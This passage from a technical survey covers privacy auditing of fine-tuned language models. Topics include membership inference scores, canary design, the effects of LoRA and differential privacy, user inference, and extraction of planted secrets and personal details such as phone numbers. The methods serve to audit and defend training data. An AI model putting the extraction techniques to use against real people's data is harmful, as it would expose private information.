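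Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's log-likelihood for "please let me know if you have any questions" from −12 to −11, and for an odd message about a late propane delivery from −200 to −160. The score is the increase, so the polite sentence scores 1 and the propane message scores 40. The propane message is therefore the better guess for a text from the training data, even though the polite sentence is still far more probable because it is common in all kinds of text.

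Subtracting the original model's likelihood can make a membership test much more accurate. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on 10,000 passages of news text and tried to tell them apart from 10,000 others. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The likelihood under the fine-tuned model alone gave 0.74, and the subtraction raised this to 0.96.

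### Why the same tests fail on pretraining data

Membership tests work poorly on pretraining data, the web-scale text on which a model is first trained. Pretraining uses an enormous number of texts, each only a few times, so a single text has little effect on the model. The tester also has no earlier version of the model trained on everything except the texts being tested.

Several early attacks on pretraining data seemed to work. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, attribute this to differences, such as in date, between the texts that were in the training data and those that were not. These differences reveal membership without the model. Once testers removed them, most attacks did no better than guessing.

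Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, developers often train on them several times, and the original model is frequently available to compare with the fine-tuned one. These conditions favour the attacker. The tester can also pick the training texts at random, which keeps the test fair.

To test models that are already trained, Rossi and colleagues use random strings that occur naturally in text, such as cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses. The tester finds one in the training data, generates many new strings by the same rule, and checks whether the model ranks the real one above the new ones. Unlike the method by Cebere and colleagues, this test doesn't require estimating how members and non-members differ, because every string was equally likely to be the real one before training. But the test measures how well the model memorizes random strings, and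 a private message may be easier or harder to memorize.

### Which words give a text away

The basic score adds up the changes in prediction error across all the words of a text, and most of these changes are uninformative. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from training texts and unseen texts. Fine-tuning reduced the average prediction error per token by 0.393 in the training texts and by 0.331 in the unseen texts. The largest reductions were equally common in both groups because they came from terms that recur throughout the collection, and a few such terms can outweigh the rest of the evidence about a single text.

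Chen and colleagues therefore compare the two models on short stretches of a text and count how many stretches suggest that the text was in the training data. Each stretch counts equally, however large the difference between the models. Across eleven datasets, this method detected an average of 14.6% of training texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack.

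Ilić and colleagues look only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. A training step raises the correct token's internal score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. This factor is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and 0.98 for one with a probability of 0.02. Training raises these scores directly for the training texts, and for other texts only if they resemble the training texts. The attack divides the sum of all increases in log-probability at the wrongly predicted tokens by the sum of all decreases.

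For a GPT-2 model fully fine-tuned on encyclopedia text, this ratio detected 66.3% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the basic score and 17.5% for the best earlier attack. An audit that detects few training texts with the basic score may therefore have missed many others, at least for ordinary text.

### What to plant

A good canary has to be unusual enough that no other training text teaches the model the same thing. But the model must also be able to learn it. The main designs balance these two needs differently:

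| Canary text | How the tester makes it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Draw every token at random from the vocabulary | Hard to learn if fine-tuning changes few parameters |
| Templated personal details | Fill a fixed sentence with an invented name, age, address, job and phone number | The canaries share much of their wording |
| Rare bigram | Take two tokens that each occur once in the training data but never side by side, and repeat the pair | Requires a search of the private data, and no user would write it |
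| Unused tokens | Use vocabulary that never occurs in the training data | Also requires a search, and real users' text contains no such tokens |
| Real opening, improbable ending | Let a model continue the start of a private text | Exposes part of a real text |
| High-temperature text | Let a model write a complete message with extra randomness | The prompt must suit the data |

*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rare bigrams because simpler canaries had led to weak attacks and therefore low bounds on leakage. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) describes an audit with unused tokens, in which Google's Gemma 2 was fine-tuned on a set of conversations where many of the model's tokens never appeared.

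Testers can also optimise canaries, as CANIFE does for a single round of federated training. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* extends this to a whole training run by computing how a small change to each canary would alter the finished model. In some settings, the optimised canaries more than doubled the lower bound on epsilon. They also worked on larger models than the one used to design them. The tests used images, which are easier to optimise than text.

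Mitchell and colleagues let a language model write the canaries. They ask the instruction-following version of Gemma 3, a later Google model, for a plausible internal email from an American energy company around the year 2000. To make the result unusual they raise the temperature $T$, a setting that changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

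If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, a temperature of 2 changes these to 75% and 25%. An infinite temperature would make all tokens equally likely. At a temperature of 0.8, the emails read like normal office correspondence. At 2, they start sensibly and drift into nonsense, and at 3 they are mostly a jumble of scripts and languages.

Planting canaries requires only a rough idea of what the private data looks like, not access to it. Testers can read the canaries and plant them several times without exposing anyone, whereas repeating a real user's email would put that user at greater risk.

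### 3,000 canaries among the Enron emails

Mitchell and colleagues tested these designs on emails from the energy company Enron that became public during a federal investigation. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 in a single pass over about 466,000 emails. For each design, they made 6,000 canaries, planted a random half in the training data and held out the rest. They scored only the first 60 tokens of each canary so that all designs were compared at the same length. Each planted canary appeared 1, 3, 10 or 30 times. At ten copies each, the planted canaries made up 6.4% of the training data.

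The leakage measure was the highest value of mu across all thresholds that left at least 30 canaries on each side. A small correction keeps this value finite, so even a perfect attack gives only 7.17. Dorseuil and colleagues showed that choosing the best threshold afterwards tends to inflate the result. These values of mu are also estimates rather than lower bounds.

High-temperature canaries gave the strongest membership signal at every number of copies. Random tokens did worse unless the tester planted 30 copies, so more unusual text is not always easier to detect. Canaries also worked across models: the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 generated a set at a temperature of 2, and with ten copies of each planted canary, the tester could perfectly separate planted from held-out canaries in the 12-billion-parameter version.

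A canary that appears ten times represents a secret that occurs in ten emails. If the training has an example-level privacy guarantee, the tester has to compare the result with the weaker bound for a group of ten examples.

Planting many copies of canaries written at a temperature of 2 or more made the model worse at predicting real emails. Mitchell and colleagues used a high share of canaries to get clear measurements and expect that a company would plant fewer. They also advise planting them in the training data of the model that the company will release, so that the test measures that model and doesn't require a second training run.

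### How LoRA limits what a model can memorise

The 12-billion-parameter runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's parameter matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + AB$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. At a rank of 64, $A$ has 64 columns and $B$ has 64 rows, which makes 512,000 numbers in total. At a rank of 4 there are 32,000.

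Mitchell and colleagues varied the LoRA rank on the 1-billion-parameter model, with ten copies of each canary. At a rank of 4, the easiest canaries to detect were those generated at temperatures of 0.8 and 1, which resemble the model's usual output. The best temperature for detection rose to 1.5 at a rank of 16 and to 2 at a rank of 64. With full fine-tuning, the model memorised even random tokens so well that the estimate reached its maximum. At a low LoRA rank, canaries that are too unusual can therefore make the model look safer than it is for ordinary text.

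LoRA can reduce leakage a great deal. Ilić and colleagues compared the two kinds of fine-tuning on the same news passages, with a LoRA rank of 16:

| Model | Parameters | Training texts detected after full fine-tuning | Training texts detected after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

These figures are for a 1% false-positive rate. The protection weakens as models grow, and 17.6% is far from negligible. The protection is also not guaranteed, since planted and held-out canaries in the Enron audit were perfectly separable after LoRA training at rank 64.

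### A noise multiplier of 0.004

The main Enron runs did not use differential privacy. In a further experiment, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model using rank-64 LoRA, with clipping and a noise multiplier of $2^{-8}$ (about 0.004). They planted each canary once.

The formal guarantee is practically worthless. The training took about 2,650 steps, and if an example could take part in all of them, the composition rule for Gaussian noise gives

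$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt{2{,}650}}{2^{-8}} \approx 13{,}000$$

Each email was used in about five steps on average, and exactly five would give a mu of 572. Even a mu of 572 would allow an attacker to identify every training example with near certainty.

The measured leakage was much lower. Mitchell and colleagues treat a mu above 1.35 as worrying. A mu of 1.35 corresponds to detecting 75% of the planted canaries at a 25% false positive rate. After about 1,325 steps, the noise had lowered mu below this level for every canary design except some model-written canaries generated at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that even minimal noise significantly reduces memorisation.

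Part of that reduction may have occurred because, at 1,325 steps, the model trained with noise had learned less about Enron's emails than the model trained with clipping alone, and so had memorised less. It needed about twice as many steps to predict unseen emails equally well. By then, model-written canaries were again above 1.35, while every other design stayed below it. A tester who had planted only random tokens, templates or rare bigrams would have wrongly concluded that this amount of noise was enough.

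### Comparing ways to fine-tune with DP

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, compared four ways of fine-tuning at the same formal epsilon: full fine-tuning, LoRA, training only the last layer, and prefix tuning, which trains extra inputs placed before the text. Their main model was Pythia 1B, whose pretraining data is public, so they could choose some private datasets that resembled that data and others that didn't, such as German Wikipedia articles and chat dialogues with summaries. The privacy guarantee covered single passages of 256 tokens.

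The table gives the average AUC of an attack that compares the fine-tuned model with the original one. "Familiar" data comes from the same sources as the pretraining data.

| Method | Familiar, no DP | Familiar, epsilon 8 | Unfamiliar, no DP | Unfamiliar, epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Last layer only | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
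| LoRA | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues tuned the methods to reach similar prediction errors, so LoRA's advantage on unfamiliar data does not simply come from learning less. Without DP, its advantage on familiar data was small. This agrees with the Enron audit, where small LoRA additions memorised only text similar to what the model had already learned. With an epsilon of 8, all four methods came close to 0.5.

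A stronger attack, which uses a second model that the attacker fine-tuned on another part of the same dataset, gave much higher values. At an epsilon of 8, its average AUC was 0.78 for familiar data and 0.73 for unfamiliar data. Marek and colleagues conclude that an epsilon of 8 leaves real risks and that familiar data leaks more even if the model never saw it in pretraining. They recommend an epsilon below 0.1.

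Some of these higher values cannot be leakage under a valid guarantee. If delta is negligible, no attack can have an AUC above

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

which is 0.525 for an epsilon of 0.1. The stronger attack reached 0.80 at that epsilon for full fine-tuning on computer code, and 0.78 at an epsilon of 8. Either the guarantee failed, or the attack separated the two groups by something other than the private training. One possible cause is the attacker's own model. If it learned from texts that served as non-members in the test, it could tell the groups apart by itself. The attack with the original model stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 at an epsilon of 0.1, within the limit. Its results also support the claim that familiar data leaks more, but at an epsilon of 8 the difference is only about 0.04.

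### Auditing text that the model generates

Some developers keep the fine-tuned model secret and release only synthetic text that it has written. A canary may never appear in this text, but it can still shift the choice of words slightly across thousands of documents. To detect such a shift, Mitchell and colleagues train another model on the synthetic text:

1. They fine-tune Gemma 3 on the Enron emails and the planted canaries.
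2. The fine-tuned model writes 100,000 synthetic emails.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those emails alone, in five passes.
4. They calculate the basic score of every canary, using this new model in place of the one from the first step.

If the synthetic emails contain traces of the planted canaries, those canaries should score higher than held-out ones. The new model must not be trained on the canaries themselves. The published pseudocode lists them as an input to the third step, which would invalidate the audit, but the accompanying description uses only synthetic emails in that step.

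An earlier attack counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate how likely each canary is. The new audit found far more:

| Canary | Copies | Mu from counting pairs | Mu from the new model | Canaries detected by the new model at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 10 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 32.7% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 10 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 17.2% |
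| Real Enron emails | 10 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2.4% |
| Temperature 2 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.4% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.8% |

Values of mu around 0.2 may be due to chance alone, because the estimate uses the best of many thresholds. If 30 canaries exceed a strict threshold, and 20 of them happen to be planted and 10 held out, mu comes out at 0.23. No value in the column for counting pairs is clearly above this level. The high values in the next column are too large to be explained by chance alone, but they may be somewhat inflated because Mitchell and colleagues report the highest mu reached during the new model's training.

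Releasing only synthetic text partly protected the training data, since attacks on the fine-tuned model itself were considerably stronger. But without DP, the planted texts, including real emails, were still detectable. The experiment used only one amount of synthetic text, so it doesn't show how quickly leakage grows as a company releases more.

### Recognising a person from other messages

In the attacks so far, the attacker knows the exact text and tests whether the model learned from it. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) studies user inference, in which the attacker instead has other texts by the same person. For instance, a colleague of Alice's could use a few emails she sent to the office to find out whether a model learned from her private ones.

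The attacker takes $m$ texts by Alice, calculates the basic score of each, and averages:

$$\hat T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{p_{\theta}(x^{(i)})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{(i)})}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability under the fine-tuned model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a similar model that was not trained on Alice's texts, such as the original. A high average suggests that the fine-tuned model has learned her habits, such as her signature, favourite phrases or usual topics.

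Kandpal and colleagues prove a limit on this average for an idealised case in which the fine-tuned model has exactly learned the mixture of all users' writing, and the reference model has learned the same mixture without Alice. With unlimited texts by Alice, the average is at most

$$\alpha\,\chi^2(\mathcal{D}_{\text{Alice}} \,\|\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{others}})$$

The factor $\alpha$ is Alice's share of the training data, and $\chi^2$ measures how much her writing differs from everyone else's. If both are small, nobody can reliably detect her participation.

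Their experiments fit this pattern. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an early open model with 125 million parameters, on three collections. The AUC was 0.88 for Enron emails, 0.66 for news articles grouped by website, and 0.56 for Reddit comments. The Enron collection had only 136 senders, who each contributed a large share and often signed with their names, while the Reddit collection had 5,194 users. One email per person was enough for an AUC of 0.73 on Enron. A model ten times as large was no more vulnerable on the news articles.

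Repeating a phrase can make a user easier to detect. Kandpal and colleagues created canary users by inserting the same phrase into all of a real user's texts. On Reddit, a ten-token phrase raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65. Limiting canary users in the news collection to five articles each, instead of 100, lowered the AUC from 0.77 to almost 0.5. Clipping gradients without adding noise made no difference, because the canary users' gradients did not have larger norms than other users' gradients.

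### What example-level and user-level DP do to the attack

Kandpal and colleagues also trained the Enron model with example-level DP, which protects one email at a time:

| Example-level epsilon | AUC | Senders detected at 5% false positives | Senders detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.881 | 27.9% | 4.4% |
| 32 | 0.679 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 8 | 0.667 | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.647 | 11.8% | 8.8% |

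The noise weakened the attack overall, but lowering epsilon from 32 to 2 made little further difference. The rise in the last column involves very few people. The percentages fit a test with 68 senders in the training data, so 4.4% is three people and 8.8% is six. The models trained with DP also predicted emails considerably worse, which may explain some of the drop in AUC.

The example-level guarantee gives these senders almost no formal protection. The median sender contributed 279 emails, so under the basic group privacy rule, even an epsilon of 2 for one email grows to several hundred for all of that sender's emails.

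User-level DP covers the attack directly. The attacker uses only the finished model and texts from outside the training data, so the post-processing rule applies. If the training satisfies Gaussian DP with a user-level mu, the AUC of any user inference attack is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

At a delta of $10^{-6}$, a user-level epsilon of 1 limits the AUC to 0.57, and an epsilon of 3 limits it to 0.68. An epsilon of 10 allows an AUC of up to 0.90, which is higher than the attack achieved on Enron without DP. That guarantee alone would not rule out an equally successful attack, although the noise would probably make the attack less successful.

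Kandpal and colleagues recommended user-level DP but did not test it, because the algorithms available in 2023 suited small federated models and did not scale to large language models. Chua and colleagues have since fine-tuned language models with user-level DP, with the considerable loss of accuracy described earlier. Their version that averages each sender's gradients always used the same number of emails per sender, and they suggest that adapting this number to each person might reduce the loss. A collection with only 136 senders would remain difficult, because the noise would be averaged over so few people.

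## Testing whether a model reproduces users' text

Extraction differs from a membership test in that the attacker does not already have the text, such as a door code or phone number, and tries to get it from the model. Testers measure this risk by ranking a planted secret among alternatives, asking the model to finish a training text, or counting the personal details it produces.

### Ranking a secret among a billion alternatives

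Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced exposure, a measure of how much a model helps someone guess a secret. The tester takes a sentence with a gap, fills the gap with a value drawn at random from a set $R$ of possible values, and plants the sentence in the training data. After training, the tester ranks all the possible sentences from most to least probable under the model. The exposure of the planted value $r$ is

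$$\text{exposure}(r) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(r)$$

Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" in a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it to predict one character at a time. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the model assigned the planted one the highest probability, so its exposure was the maximum, $\log_2 10^9 \approx 29.9$ bits. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been 19.9 bits. In the middle of the ranking, its exposure would have been 1 bit, the typical value for a number that the model has never seen. The second most probable number differed from the planted one by one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

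The comparison is fair because the secret is a random nine-digit number, so a model should not assign it a higher probability than other nine-digit numbers unless it was in the training data.

Ranking a billion sentences is slow, so testers usually compare the planted secret with a random sample of alternatives. If one in a thousand is at least as probable as the secret, the exposure is about 10 bits. With a sample of two million, testers cannot measure an exposure above 21 bits. To estimate higher values, Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the sampled log-probabilities and extrapolated.

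They also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Canaries that appeared once among a billion training sequences had negligible exposure. Even 10,000 copies raised exposure only to about 10, too low for their extraction methods to recover the canary.

Exposure is still in use; *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it to detect slight memorisation that does not appear in the model's generated text. Exposure values depend on the set of alternatives, so values from two studies are comparable only if the sets are similar.

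### Getting the model to write the secret

A secret with maximum exposure may still never appear on a user's screen. In the nine-digit experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the planted number began with 2. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next character, would have missed the planted number even though it was the most probable number overall. An attacker who knows part of the secret can do better. In a similar experiment with a planted social security number, the model completed the number once Carlini and colleagues had typed its first two to four digits.

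A prefix-completion test gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, ran this test on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 1,000 passages from its pretraining data, generated 20 continuations of each, and kept the most probable one. The rate of exact matches was 45.0% when decoding with a penalty on repeated words and 50.8% with a tuned mixture of settings. Generating more than about 20 continuations added little. Model size had a much larger effect, with rates of 19.8% for a model with 125 million parameters and 70.6% for one with 6 billion. The passages came from a benchmark whose designers chose text that is fairly easy to extract, so these rates do not apply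 to training data in general.

To count leaked personal details, a tester prompts the model with phrases that often precede a name, a birthday or an address, and counts how many real details from the private data appear in the output. This test does not require the beginning of any particular text, and it is close to what a real attacker would do. But a model can also produce a common name or a plausible birthday by chance, so the tester needs to compare the count with that of a model that never saw the private data.

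### Planted phrases in a simulation

Two Google studies from 2020 used rankings and prefix completion to test keyboard models. In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) investigated which parts of federated learning affect memorisation. They divided Stack Overflow posts among about 392,000 simulated users with 2,000 words each and trained a next-word model with 1.3 million parameters, small enough for a phone.

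The researchers planted 90 test phrases, called canaries, each made of five random words, such as "dns scoring investigate compact auto". Each canary went into the data of between 4 and 103 users, where it replaced about 1%, 10% or 100% of their examples, so it appeared between 13 and 24,500 times. They then gave the model the first word and checked whether the remaining four ranked above two million random alternatives. In a stricter test, the canary had to be the top result of a beam search, which builds a continuation word by word and keeps the five most probable partial versions at each step.

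| Order of the data | Training method | Canaries ranked first (of 90) | Canaries completed (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Ordinary | 52–54 | 42–45 |
| Shuffled | Federated averaging | 65–69 | 56–58 |
| Grouped by user | Ordinary | 37–51 | 19–39 |
| Grouped by user | Federated averaging | 19–26 | 0–2 |

The ranges cover different batch sizes, and all the models predicted about equally well. Grouping the data by user reduced memorisation with both training methods. Federated averaging reduced it further on grouped data but increased it on shuffled data.

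The number of updates that contain a canary probably explains much of this. Suppose 100 users hold 24,500 copies of a canary between them. In a round with 5,000 of the 392,000 users, only one or two of those 100 take part on average. Shuffling scatters the copies across almost 24,000 simulated users, so about 300 updates in every round push the model towards the same phrase.

Thakkar and colleagues then added clipping, with a clipping norm of 0.2, and noise, with a noise multiplier of 1. Each round had 5,000 users. The results for data grouped by user were as follows, with a delta of $10^{-7}$:

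| Passes over the data | Protection | Formal epsilon | Ranked first | Completed | Correct next words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | None | 26 | 2 | 24.5% |
| 100 | Clipping | None | 11 | 0 | 24.0% |
| 100 | Clipping and noise | 18.8 | 12 | 0 | 23.3% |
| 10 | Clipping | None | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 10 | Clipping and noise | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 20.7% |

Thakkar and colleagues attribute the lowest memorisation to DP, but here clipping alone produced the whole reduction. Noise helped on shuffled data, lowering the number of canaries ranked first from 58 to 48. The zeros after ten passes are weak evidence that an epsilon of 5.6 protects users' text, because the model with clipping alone also scored zero and both models had learned less.

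### Planted phrases on real phones

Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, moved the test to Google's live keyboard system. They trained a Spanish next-word model for about three weeks, over 2,000 rounds with 20,000 clients in each. The clipping norm was 0.8, and the noise on each parameter of the average had a standard deviation of 0.000032. Multiplying that standard deviation by 20,000 and dividing by the clipping norm gives a noise multiplier of 0.8. In a live comparison, the model predicted the right word 11.03% of the time, against 10.24% for the baseline, an older type of model.

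Training used 189 artificial devices, with 200 sentences each, alongside the real phones. Together, the artificial devices carried 27 canaries, each made of five random words. For each canary, the tester supplied the first two words, ranked the last three against two million random alternatives, and checked whether the canary was among the top five results of a beam search.

| Devices sharing the canary | Copies per device | Approximate ranks of the three canaries | Completed |
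|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 637,000; 1,550,000; 1,600,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 14 | 1,600; 41,000; 542,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 200 | 270,000; 347,000; 894,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 281,000; 308,000; 1,370,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 1; 16; 762 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 200 | 263; 904; 4,900 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 3,700; 112,000; 129,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 16 | 200 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 of 3 |

The model completed no canary that was on a single device, even when the device contained nothing else. One of these canaries reached rank 1,600, an exposure of about 10. If the model had learned nothing about the nine single-device canaries, there would be a less than 1% chance of any of them ranking that high, so it had probably learned a little of this one. Among canaries on four devices, those with 14 copies leaked more than those with 200. This may be due to chance, since there were only three canaries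 for each number of copies and one training run.

The test was harsher than normal use because the artificial devices were always available. Each took part in about 1,150 rounds, 10 to 100 times as often as a real phone. Without amplification by sampling, 1,150 rounds at a noise multiplier of 0.8 give a mu of 42, a formal bound that rules out practically nothing. The single-device canaries were therefore much safer than the bound guaranteed, at least against these two attacks.

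Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated that an ordinary phone would have an epsilon of 5.36 if the server sampled uniformly from four million phones. They did not claim this guarantee, because the server could not sample that way. Xu and colleagues explain that Google later switched to DP-FTRL for this reason. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) dates the first keyboard model with a formal guarantee to February 2022 and reports that all new language models for the keyboard now require DP.

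### When several people type the same secret

The jump from one device to sixteen follows from what user-level DP promises. Suppose only Alice types a certain nine-digit number. A model trained without her data has no information about the number, which therefore ranks first with a probability of one in a billion. Training with her data can multiply this probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus delta. For any exposure of $b$ bits, the same argument gives

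$$\Pr[\text{exposure} \ge b] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,2^{-b} + \delta$$

At an epsilon of 5, a secret number with a billion possible values ranks first among them with a probability of at most 148 in a billion, plus delta. The same epsilon allows an attacker who is 10% sure that a particular user took part in training to become 94% sure. The number is safer because the attacker must choose between a billion possibilities instead of two. Shorter secrets have less protection, and for a four-digit door code the limit is 148 in 10,000, or about 1.5%, plus delta.

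If $k$ people typed the number, a model has no information about it only if it was trained without any of their data. The group privacy rule then raises epsilon to $k\varepsilon$ and also increases delta. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the example of a user-level epsilon of 1 and a delta of $10^{-8}$, which become 16 and 0.53 for a group of 16. The formula used earlier for Alice's 200 messages gives a smaller delta of 0.05, but the guarantee is very weak either way because $e^{16}$ is about 8.9 million.

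Gaussian noise allows a tighter calculation, because mu grows in proportion to the size of the group. The probability that the shared secret ranks first is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{|R|}\right) + k\mu\right)$$

For a secret with a billion possible values and a mu of 1.27, the value for Google's later Spanish keyboard model, the limits are:

| People who typed the secret | Mu for the group | Highest possible chance that it ranks first |
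|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | About 1 in 900,000 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 3.82 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 5.09 | 18% |
| 5 | 6.36 | 64% |

These are upper limits, and an actual model may leak far less. But the guarantee does not prevent a model from memorising a wi-fi password that a whole office has typed. This is partly deliberate, because McMahan and colleagues wanted models to learn patterns that many users share without memorising one person's unique text, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish a popular greeting from a popular password. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that a model must learn phrases from fairly small groups to serve those groups well. Their model also had a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 words, so it could not suggest a password outside that list, whoever typed it.

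### Personal details from other organisations

Recent work has moved from phones to organisations that jointly fine-tune a large language model. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated five clients with Chinese legal documents of the kind courts might hold. One client follows the protocol but tries to extract personal details, such as names and addresses, from another client's documents. It takes the 50 tokens that precede each such detail in its own documents and prompts the shared model with them.

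The victim had 8,870 details that did not occur in the attacker's files. With about 71,000 prompts and 15 attempts at each, the attack recovered 19.7% to 30.7% of these details from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker also used shorter and overlapping prompts, three million in total, the share recovered from Qwen1-8B rose from 22.9% to 56.2%. This took 45 million queries, about one in 9,000 of which yielded a new detail. Further fine-tuning on the attacker's own data raised the share to 56.6%.

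Most of these details did not leak through federated fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues also attacked the original models, and Baichuan2-7B produced 2,566 of the victim's details before fine-tuning and 2,568 afterwards. They treat the 407 details that only the fine-tuned model produced as memorised. However, the original model produced 405 that the fine-tuned model did not, and random sampling alone could cause differences in both directions. For Qwen1-8B, the total rose from 2,319 to 2,483. In another test, they replaced the labelled details in the training data with asterisks, and the attack still recovered 2,017 details, compared with 2,034 without the asterisks.

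Hu and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the documents in pretraining and that the labelling missed some details. Guessing is another likely explanation. Addresses, birthdays and names were recovered most often, and the test counts any output that begins with one of the victim's details, even if the attacker cannot tell whose birthday it is. Their prefix-completion test gives better evidence of memorisation. In that test, the federated models reproduced training text more closely than models without fine-tuning, but less closely than models fine-tuned on all the clients' data in one place.

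Hu and colleagues used LoRA and did not test differential privacy. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* reports that LoRA itself reduces memorisation in federated fine-tuning up to tenfold. An experiment with phone numbers outside federated learning suggests that the absolute rate of memorisation can still be high.

### Recovering phone numbers and recognising the right ones

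Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on 14,500 ordinary Enron emails and 2,000 emails that contained a phone number. They then supplied the text before each number and used greedy decoding. Without DP, the models reproduced these shares of the numbers exactly:

| Model | One copy of the email | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
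| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |

The rates for single copies may overstate how much leaks from one email. The Enron emails have long been public, so the original models may have already memorized some of the phone numbers, and people often repeat their number in other messages. These factors don't explain as easily why the rates increase with repetition.

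An attacker also needs to know which of the model's answers are correct. Al Sahili and colleagues found that membership scores add little to the model's own probability for the text. In the GPT-Neo test, choosing the most probable continuation gave 50.8% exact matches, and the best of ten other scores gave 51.0%. The scores helped somewhat more in deciding whether to trust the chosen continuation. At a 5% false positive rate, the probability alone identified 37.2% of the correct continuations, while a score that compares the continuation's probability with and without its prefix identified 40.9%.

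For the phone numbers, the probability alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.91 on both models. Comparing the probability with and without the prefix worked slightly better on Qwen and worse on Llama. An attacker can therefore discard many wrong answers without a sophisticated membership test.

### Extraction after fine-tuning with DP

Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, measured how DP changes exposure. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text in which a repeated canary, "The secret code is hzdh0831", made up 0.25% of the training examples. The weaker attack required the model to produce the whole code, while the stronger one gave it everything except the last character.

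The alternatives were 1,000 texts that the model generated, so exposure could not exceed about 10 bits. The values therefore can't be compared with those from the nine-digit experiment, where exposure could reach about 30 bits. The stronger attack can also reveal little, because a missing digit has only ten possible values.

Without DP, exposure reached the maximum for full fine-tuning and LoRA. It was much lower for prefix tuning and the similar P-tuning. An epsilon of 50 was enough to reduce exposure substantially for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and lowering epsilon further reduced it again, but by less. The noise also made all the models worse at predicting text, especially those with prefix tuning, so part of the drop in exposure may be because the models learned less.

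The formal guarantee does not explain this protection, because it covers a single training example and the canary appears about 92 times (0.25% of 36,718 examples). Under the basic group privacy rule, even an epsilon of 1 for one example becomes 92 for all the copies, which would allow the model to reproduce the code every time.

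## Testing what can be read from the updates that clients send

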